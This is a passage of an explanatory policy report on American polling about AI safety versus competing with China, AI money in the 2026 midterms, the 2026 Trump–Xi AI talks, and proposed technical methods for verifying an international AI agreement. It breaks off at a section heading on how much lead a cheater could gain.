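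| POLITICO, May 2026 | People who voted for Trump in 2024 | Safe, well-regulated AI even if China develops faster, or the fastest development to beat China even with fewer safeguards | MAGA voters: 42% each; others: 54% for safety |

The Fox News question only implied that a careful approach might let China catch up, while this was explicit in the other two. That may be one reason the POLITICO result is closer. Another possible reason is that POLITICO's figures here cover only Trump voters, and Republicans are less keen on regulation than Democrats. Even so, Swartz found that more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them, including when the question mentioned losing the lead.

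Voters who choose safety still care about the competition. In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters, conducted in March 2025, majorities wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. Majorities also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI.

Both AI safety and U.S. leadership in AI can look overwhelmingly popular when poll questions mention no trade-off. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. A headline from the research organisation RAND reads *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. The public can hold both views, and neither finding shows what people would give up for either goal.

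Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm for winning. Of 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it mattered little or not at all. Among Republicans, 54% thought it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

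Pew also asked which country was ahead. Only 12% of Americans named the United States, while 36% named China, 18% thought the two were level and 33% weren't sure. This makes the Change Research result harder to interpret, because someone who thinks China is already ahead would see little to lose in accepting rules that might give it the lead. The same belief could also help a politician who wants to race, much as Kennedy used the missile gap. Pew did not ask people to choose between leadership and safety, so its poll can't show which effect is stronger.

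### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It asked them to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI.

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful systems or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |
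| Mandatory safety standards or the temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |

The ban would have lasted until research proved such systems safe. Support for it was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publicised a 2025 poll in which 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe, almost the same as the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation. A politician who read only that poll might conclude that most voters want a pause, when many of them may just want some rules.

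The institute's questions don't ask voters to weigh safety against China's progress, so its 78% isn't comparable with the POLITICO figures. The institute found less support for foreign policy measures. Export controls had the support of 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats, but only 49% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats favoured coordinating standards with allies. Voters might be even more divided about working with a rival.

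### Caution at home and trust in Beijing

A voter can want strict rules for American companies and still think China would break any agreement. The conservative think tank American Compass (2026) asked about China more directly in a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, conducted from 1 to 5 May 2026. Seven in ten agreed that because the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, anything that helps one can help the other.

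The survey offered a compromise in which China could buy AI chips a year or two behind the best, but 58% of respondents wanted to ban all sales. Another 33% would sell only the less advanced chips, and 9% would sell the best ones. American Compass itself wants a complete ban on sales of advanced AI chips to China, but its question included arguments for and against selling, and the full wording is public.

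Trump's policy in 2026 was close to the compromise, since he allowed sales of the H200 but kept the ban on the better Blackwell chips. About two-thirds of Republicans in the survey wanted no sales at all, yet he faced little backlash from his own party for most of the year. Many voters therefore hold an opinion on chips that they don't act on, either because they trust Trump or because they care more about other issues. Leaders should be cautious about using any of these polls to predict whether voters will punish them.

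Before Trump's trip to Beijing that May, 66% of the same respondents wanted him to seek a deal that increased economic cooperation, while 12% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further. American Compass classed 39% as strong "China Hawks", who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both its investment in America and sales of AI chips. Even among them, 55% preferred a deal and 24% a hard line. But the question was about trade, which has visible benefits, and not about whether America should hold back its own AI in return for a Chinese promise.

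Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, came closer to asking that question. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May, and 77% supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, with 9% opposed. But respondents were told that Trump could force China to "agree to American rules", under which terrorists couldn't use AI to build biological weapons, AI would never control nuclear weapons and America would set the global standard. In that agreement, China makes most of the concessions and neither side cheats.

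The poll also named a president whom most respondents had reason to trust. Support might be lower for a Democrat offering the same terms, as research on the hawk's advantage predicts. The poll could have tested this cheaply by asking half the sample about a Democrat instead.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems with an experiment in December 2025. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. They randomly varied whether the proposals put safety or innovation first, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules, so that they could estimate how much each feature mattered.

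Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. Americans clearly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and their leaning toward safety was not statistically significant. International rules were popular in the other five countries, so interest in them was lowest in the two main rivals, the United States and China.

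### What a test of blame would look like

These surveys measure what people want before anything has gone wrong, but a leader deciding whether to sign an agreement has to guess what they will think afterwards. Suppose that signing would raise a president's approval by 4 points, but that he would lose 20 points if voters learned that China had cheated. A poll on the day of the signing would show the gain but not the possible loss. Signing would raise his expected approval only if the chance of that discovery were below 20% (4/20). At 30%, he should expect to lose 2 points overall (4 − 0.3 × 20).

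Voters could also blame a president who raced if a rushed American system caused a disaster, since eight in ten had favored a careful approach. AI might then differ from nuclear weapons, because voters seldom punished leaders for building too many of those, despite the dangers. But this too is a guess, because the poll measured voters' preferences and not whom they would blame.

None of the polls above measured blame for either error, and Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals didn't include a threat from China or a broken agreement. Mattes and Weeks's Arctic experiment did show voters a president whom China had exploited, but it wasn't about AI and didn't include a needless race.

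A direct test would compare voters' approval of a president across three versions of a story. In the first, China cheats on an agreement with the president and secretly builds a banned AI system. In the other two, the president refuses an agreement and races needlessly, and China builds the system openly. Voters learn that the race was needless in only one of these two versions. All three could end in the same disaster, such as a cyberattack by the Chinese system that closes hospitals in several states for a week. Because the attacker and the damage are the same, a difference in approval could not come from a difference in harm.

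The researchers should also ask participants a few weeks earlier whether they prefer a careful or a rapid approach to AI. They could then see how many supporters of caution turn against a president who chose caution and was cheated. Further versions could test political cover by changing the president's reputation or saying that inspectors had caught the violation early.

If approval is near 50%, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect a 5-point difference between two groups four times out of five, or roughly 4,700 people for the three basic versions. With a sample the size of the Fox News poll split three ways, chance alone could produce a gap of more than 7 points about one time in twenty. Even a large experiment would leave out the months that opponents spend telling voters whom to blame.

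### China and AI in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections offer evidence of how people voted, though they weren't voting on an agreement with China. Much of the AI money in the campaign came through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

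Most of it came from two networks. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws, and its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic.

Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York that June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and didn't oppose regulation.

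In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race: $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races where crypto or AI super PACs had spent money and the result was known by the morning after the election. The super PACs' side lost nine. In a longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White explains why the groups' own success rates can mislead. The main crypto network claimed to have won about 92% of its races, but it had funded many candidates who were certain to win anyway. It won 10 of 18 competitive races. Most of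 the money in White's totals came from crypto, so the totals are weak evidence about AI.

Republicans also did badly overall that year. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those helped by supporters of regulation, so Graham might have lost even without any argument about AI. But in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win.

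Much of that anger was local. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, as communities worried about energy costs. Someone who votes against a data centre because of their electricity bill may not mind the government building it in another state. The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative to a ban included safety rules and job protections, so some opponents wanted conditions more than a halt.

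Candidates from both parties supported restraint on AI at home. Cama (2026), in *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*, reported that in August 2026 Rogers, who was running for an open Senate seat, supported a pause on building data centres. He took this position even though AI companies disliked it and his party was seen as hawkish.

Politicians also cited China when arguing against restrictions on AI. In September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development because "China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). The next day Trump described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres in a post and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*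 (Edelson, 2026). He also warned "Traitors" to beware in the same post.

Nine days later, while Trump and Xi were meeting, leading Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported this alongside the dispute over chip sales. Republicans were accusing supporters of limits on American AI of helping China, while Democrats were attacking Trump for being too accommodating toward it. A president who accepted limits in a deal with Beijing could face both charges.

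Republicans lost their majorities despite their warnings, but voters were also weighing many other issues. Johnson was also attacking a moratorium that would have bound only American companies, so the election can't show whether his argument would be more or less persuasive against an agreement that bound China too.

### Whether politicians misread the voters

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American AI policy, which stresses innovation and the market, does not match what citizens, including Americans, want. They also find that people with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others do. Politicians who spend their time with such people might underestimate the demand for caution. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, seemed to think some on his own side had misjudged that demand. He told POLITICO that most Republican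 voters did not accept that no rules would be best.

But a gap between policy and public opinion doesn't prove that politicians have misread voters. They may know what voters want and disagree, or put donors first. And the people Lundgren and Tallberg call elites are survey respondents with good jobs, not elected officials. To show that politicians are mistaken, researchers would have to ask them to predict poll results in their own districts and compare the predictions with the actual results.

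Politicians also have to consider how strongly people feel. Suppose 80 of 100 voters prefer caution and 20 prefer speed. If 5% of the first group and 30% of the second would change their vote over the issue, a politician who chooses caution gains 4 votes and loses 6. The 2026 campaign suggests that voters with strong feelings about data centres mostly wanted restraint, but that may not hold for a treaty with China. A poll taken before any betrayal also doesn't contradict a politician who expects voters to become much harsher after one.

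Some politicians, including Rogers, did change their position or become bolder as the issue grew. After the election, Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that his colleagues were "beginning to wake up" to public concern about AI.

### Slotkin's pause and chip ban

On 6 December 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models and building new data centres in the United States, and for a halt to sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She presented the plan as a matter of national security. She also proposed a joint committee of Congress on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. The plan also includes an AI Bill of Rights (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium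 on advanced AI projects*).

Slotkin can use the chip ban to answer Johnson. If America paused while China kept buying American chips, China would find it easier to catch up, so stopping the sales makes a pause less risky and harder to call naive. The ban's immediate effect would be small, because Nvidia had already stopped shipping its licensed chips to China in November. It would mainly prevent Trump from letting sales resume or expand.

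Slotkin probably had reasons beyond political cover for adding the chip ban. She and seven other Democrats had already called Trump's decision to allow H200 sales a "colossal economic and national security failure" in a statement from her office, *Slotkin, Colleagues, Voice Opposition to President Trump’s Authorization to Sell NVIDIA H200*. The military spending that Carter and Obama offered for their treaties offset some of the restraint, whereas a chip ban leaves the American pause intact and is meant to slow China as well.

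The plan as a whole may not be popular, even though each half has polled well. If 58% of voters want to ban chip sales and 63% prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, as few as 21% could hold both views (58 + 63 − 100). The overlap is probably larger, since Change Research found majorities both for strict rules at home and for slowing China. Support for the temporary ban would fall below 63% if an opponent offered mandatory standards rather than no regulation.

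Slotkin has less to fear from voters than many of her colleagues, because she won her seat in 2024 and doesn't have to defend it until 2030. Her pause doesn't require a promise from China, so China could overtake the United States without breaking one. Voters might blame her just as much for that as for being cheated. The plan would be harder to turn into an agreement, because the United States would have stopped its own most advanced work while trying to hold back China's. Beijing could see the pause as good faith or the chip ban as hostility, and American negotiators might later have to offer chips in return for Chinese limits.

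## The Trump–Xi talks on AI in 2026

By the time Slotkin announced her plan, Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to keep talking and to set up a way to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to Bessent, they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither leader accepted a limit on how capable his country's systems could become.

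| Meeting | Result on AI | What American leaders said about competition |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An agreement to keep discussing guardrails | America must still run the fastest |
| Washington, September | A formal dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | New guardrails could threaten America's lead |
| Shenzhen, November | An understanding about human involvement in military decisions | American companies must stay ahead |

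### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. His government had just given voters several reasons to distrust China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and charges against a California mayor for acting as an illegal agent of China. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser had also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

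Mitchell (2026) reported in *Hegseth* that Trump and Xi discussed guardrails on AI and how to stop bad actors from exploiting powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had exposed major security flaws in software. Two weeks later Pete Hegseth, Trump's secretary of war, said the two countries had agreed to continue the discussion. He called such conversations productive, then added, "it's also our job to run the fastest".

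The White House mostly promoted the trip as a trade success, and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) opened by announcing deals for American workers, farmers and industry. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' summaries and found that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. Liu called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". The ambiguity is useful to a leader who fears blame because a rival can't clearly break an undefined promise.

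### Washington in September

Fears about AI had grown by the time Xi came to Washington on 23 September. That day Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they wanted standards for developing and testing the most advanced models, human control over autonomous systems, and technology to verify that both sides complied. They argued that protecting American "safety and leadership" in AI would take international cooperation, so even supporters of a deal promised it would help America lead.

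The letter gave Trump some political cover, since senators who had publicly asked for a deal would have found it awkward to call a deal naive. But it didn't protect him from his own party, and other Democrats were attacking him that week for being too accommodating toward Xi. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, had urged him two weeks earlier to avoid "strategic concessions" and use the summit to check on promises China had already made.

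Bessent had done most of the negotiating on AI before Xi arrived. He discussed it with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue within those talks, according to a Chinese business news report, 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

The White House announced the results late on Friday 25 September. The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", and open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

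The White House also said that China had agreed to use Trump's term. The next day, the Chinese government published its own version, which still used "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The difference is trivial, but it shows how hard it could be to prove that either government had broken a more important promise if each publishes its own account of the agreement.

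Trump did not present the agreement as a step toward limits. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that he intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Earlier that month, he had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Mills also quoted Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". That may be because Bessent's talks had already produced the plan for the channel.

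### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But he also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

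Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the regional summit there to oppose global rules that could constrain AI.

The next day, Bessent described the military understanding on television as one of the trip's major achievements. In May the administration had mainly advertised trade, but now, with the midterms over, it was openly taking credit for an AI agreement with China. Bessent still talked about winning, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

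Bessent described the leaders' agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation would begin without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and AI-controlled drones then chose their own targets, that would break the first version but not the second.

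China's summary was even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It didn't mention a military understanding. Official summaries leave out a lot, so the omission doesn't mean Bessent invented the understanding, but Chinese officials could later say they had agreed to something narrower.

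### Whether the dialogue has met

In September both governments promised a "next" exchange in or by November, which suggests that they counted the conversation between Bessent and He as the first. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also called the November exchange the "next round". But on 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the Chinese department responsible, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻.

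It isn't clear whether the November session took place. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described it as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's summary of the meeting nor Reuters' report of his interview after it mentions a session.

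EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements about the channel didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two governments may have settled this privately. The dialogue's only visible results so far are an agreement to hold talks and a channel whose rules are not public.

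### What America would lose if China broke its word

A leader takes little political risk by accepting a promise that would do little harm if the rival broke it. If China stopped attending the dialogue, American officials would lose some time. If China hid an AI accident, the United States would know no less than it did before the channel existed, as long as officials didn't take China's silence as proof that nothing had gone wrong.

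The military understanding could matter more in a war, since a country that let AI launch attacks might act faster than one that waited for a person to approve them. It also appears to cover more than nuclear weapons, unlike the 2024 accord. But Bessent didn't say the United States would have to give up any system or change any plan to comply. If American forces already intended to keep humans involved, they would be no worse off if China cheated than if there were no agreement.

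Xi also gives up little by repeatedly calling for human control. Almost any government would say it wants to control its AI, and the phrase leaves open how much a system may do before a person steps in.

Small promises can still be useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts valued the September agreements because the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The channel could also help each government judge how far to trust the other. If China reported an accident that American intelligence had already detected, American officials would have some reason to trust its next report. They would learn less if China reported only accidents it expected them to find anyway.

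### Too thin or too trusting

People who wanted more from the talks are easier to find than people who called them naive. The senators asked for a formal agreement, and the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Caixin article that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement and argued that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. DigiChina, a Stanford project, had already collected specialists' doubts in its *Forum* about how much the channels announced in May would achieve.

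The Heritage Foundation came closest to warning that Trump might trust China too much, though its advice to avoid concessions was not specifically about AI. Its *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the Beijing summit, concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would be about managing tensions and "testing commitments". A hawk with this view has no reason to object to a dialogue as long as the United States makes no concessions.

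The mild reaction from hawks is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to real limits. They may have trusted Trump because of his reputation, or they may have seen nothing in the agreements worth attacking, and only an agreement with larger concessions could show which explanation is right.

### How limits might look from Beijing

Chinese officials publicly welcomed the talks, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). In May, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) had called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising." Xinhua's reports on the September and November meetings don't accuse the United States of using limits as a trap. But Trump hadn't proposed any limits on AI development, so the talks don't show whether Chinese officials would be suspicious of such a proposal.

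Both governments would have reasons to be suspicious of a proposed limit on AI. Suppose that American systems score 100 on a capability scale and Chinese systems score 60. A mutual pause would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. If both countries instead agreed to stop at 120, China could erase the American lead. A Chinese official might therefore see the pause as a trap, and an American official might see the 120 limit the same way, even if neither was biased against the other side.

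Bessent's remarks the day after the Shenzhen meeting would strengthen that suspicion, since a government determined to stay ahead is likely to prefer limits that keep it ahead. New chip restrictions three days before the meeting also suggested that the US wanted to stay ahead. Calling Chinese suspicion reactive devaluation would require showing that it went further than this evidence justified.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, gives a more detailed view of what China might want. It proposes that the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour means a model is seriously out of control. It also calls for rules on which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one fails to report. It further calls for China to take full part in discussions of AI and for more countries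 to have a voice.

These demands are stricter than anything in the published September agreement. They could reflect real concern about accidents. But strict reporting might also suit China if American companies have the most advanced models, and therefore the incidents that would reveal the most, so an American hawk could call the proposal a trap. The request for full participation suggests that some people in China worry about having to follow rules written mainly by others.

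Much less is known about what Xi risks at home. He faces no voters, and by Goldfien's argument he has less need than Trump to persuade the public that an agreement is wise. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. A leader who greatly feared looking soft on America would probably have sent someone else. But the warm welcome involved no concession on technology, and senior officials could oppose AI limits without the public knowing.

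American officials may also increase suspicion in China when they try to reassure their own voters. A promise to "run the fastest" makes talks easier to defend in Washington, but Chinese hawks can quote it against anyone who favours restraint. Samm Sacks heard a similar complaint in Shanghai in 2025 about Trump's AI Action Plan.

### Why the results were modest

Some of the detail may be missing because the negotiators were short of time. According to the Chinese commentary, someone involved in the negotiations said the September talks had been very rushed, so the two sides left specific problems for November. But a lack of time would not explain why Trump publicly opposed stronger rules, or why neither government had put limits on AI development on the agenda.

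The conflict over chips offers a fuller explanation. China might want chips in return for accepting limits, but the United States would see those chips as a way for China to break the limits. Bessent and He were also negotiating tariffs in September, so progress on AI could depend on unrelated disputes. The consultant George Chen told Ng that it was easier to make progress on agricultural trade than on AI or export controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust.

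Distrust would be a good reason to refuse limits that nobody could check. The accusations of theft before the Beijing summit were evidence about China's conduct as well as material for American hawks. But distrust explains the vagueness of the incident channel less fully, because a government that doubts its rival's good faith should want precise reporting rules. It might still keep the rules vague to avoid revealing weaknesses in its own systems.

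Sarah Kreps, one of the political scientists behind the ratification premium, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. On this view, leaders could find little to agree on even if they understood each other perfectly and faced no unfair blame.

Trump may also think that AI is not dangerous enough to justify limits. The news report *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Under the threshold formula, a president who thinks needless racing would do only a tenth of the harm of being cheated should accept limits only if the chance that China would cheat is below about 9% (1 / 11). Such a president would turn down most deals even if he had no bias against China and no fear of voters.

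Trump's opposition to stricter rules at home fits this explanation, since those rules wouldn't require him to trust China. It also fits his stated wish to preserve American leadership, because rules that bound only American companies could help Chinese ones catch up. His dismissals of the danger may not be sincere, since a president who wants to race has a reason to play down the risks. He did approve a channel for serious incidents, although someone could support that merely to avoid misunderstandings.

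Of these explanations, fear of blame is the hardest to find in Trump's conduct. Soon after his party's heavy losses in the midterms, he called Xi "my friend" and the two hugged on camera. If voters had been holding him back from limits on AI, he might have become more open to them after the election, since he can't run for president again. The understanding on military decisions was a small step toward limits, but he also tightened the chip rules and spoke against global regulation.

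Fear of blame may have had more influence on how officials described the talks. Hegseth was speaking to a conservative news site when he made his remark about running the fastest, and its readers might have disliked the idea of helping China. But Bessent gave his warning about illusions to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes engagement between the two countries. He may have been thinking of the wider audience who would read about his speech, or both men may simply have believed what they said.

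The evidence on the hawk's advantage suggests that Trump was in a better position than most presidents to defend a real limit on AI. Most Republican voters polled in May had also backed a deal with China, though on terms very favourable to America. He never tested that support, and his public remarks suggest he didn't want to.

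## Proposals for verifying an AI agreement with China

A president who wanted real limits on AI would have to explain how he would know whether China was keeping them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered rules for the largest AI projects, which use thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would need to confirm four claims:

- The models a country declares, and their outputs, came from the computing it says produced them.
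- Those models meet the rules, for example by passing a safety test.
- The country's known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no hidden data centres big enough to break the rules.

A country that wanted to cheat would look for the claim easiest to fake, so even excellent monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if hidden ones were easy to build.

### Finding the chips

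Most proposals start by counting chips, because every large AI system needs them and few companies can make them. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically possible today but don't assess the legal and political obstacles.

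Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China, but not to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

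A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, a method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls delay-based location verification. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

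Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of power, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A site with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container and looks like any other air-conditioned building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried.

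### Checking what the chips did

A registered data centre could still cheat by training a banned model while claiming only to run an approved one. Training and running a model put different demands on a chip, so measuring the electricity it draws is one way to tell them apart. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a sensor clipped around a chip's power cable recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched back and forth between permitted work and secret training, and it usually did so within about three seconds.

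The program raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but at that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Engineers could reduce the number by investigating only alarms that persist or affect many chips at once. A more serious weakness is that the program can miss secret training if the operator was already training when the "permitted" work was recorded.

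A chip's electricity use shows what kind of work it is doing, but not which model it is training or on what data. Inspectors could find out by copying everything, but no government or company would agree to that. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes using devices on the network cables to record the data passing between chips. The operator would commit to those records before knowing which ones inspectors will check. Inspectors would then pick some at random and repeat the computation on isolated machines to see whether the results match. If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 would expose at least one 95% of the time.

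The commitment is a short string of characters calculated from the data. It reveals nothing about the data but no longer matches if anyone changes the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the tests in a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard together. The inspecting country would learn whether its rival had followed the rules without seeing the rival's models.

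Mathematical proofs could provide part of the verification. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given answer came from it. This would help confirm that a company was using an approved model, but it wouldn't show what else the same chips were doing.

The oldest methods rely on people. Inspectors can visit sites and interview staff, and governments can protect and reward insiders who report cheating. Suppose 500 people know about a secret project, and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 39%, but it falls to 5% if only 50 people know. Insiders are therefore most useful against large projects, which satellites are also more likely to find.

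### Which methods are ready

The table combines assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence work | In use, though governments can't rely on them to see inside data centres |
| Inspectors, interviews and reports by insiders | Quick to set up, but of uncertain reliability |
| Security features in existing chips | Available on some leading chips, but not yet secure enough to rely on |
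| Sensors and network devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work, with open questions about use on a large scale |
| New features inside chips | Several years, because new chips would have to replace old ones |

Harack and colleagues judged that in 2025 nobody could have verified rules on computing in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. That effort may have barely begun. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI companies were still asking the US government to support the work, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, which builds verification tools, was testing a system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, had assigned a government-funded team to try to defeat its methods and publish the results.

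Some agreements could start sooner. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes that checking that a data centre only runs approved models is probably easier than checking that it trains new ones within agreed limits. Governments could therefore start with a ban on all training, though Lui warns against relying on that approach alone. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a blogger's review of the field, concludes that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once better tools were available.

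### How much lead a cheater could gain

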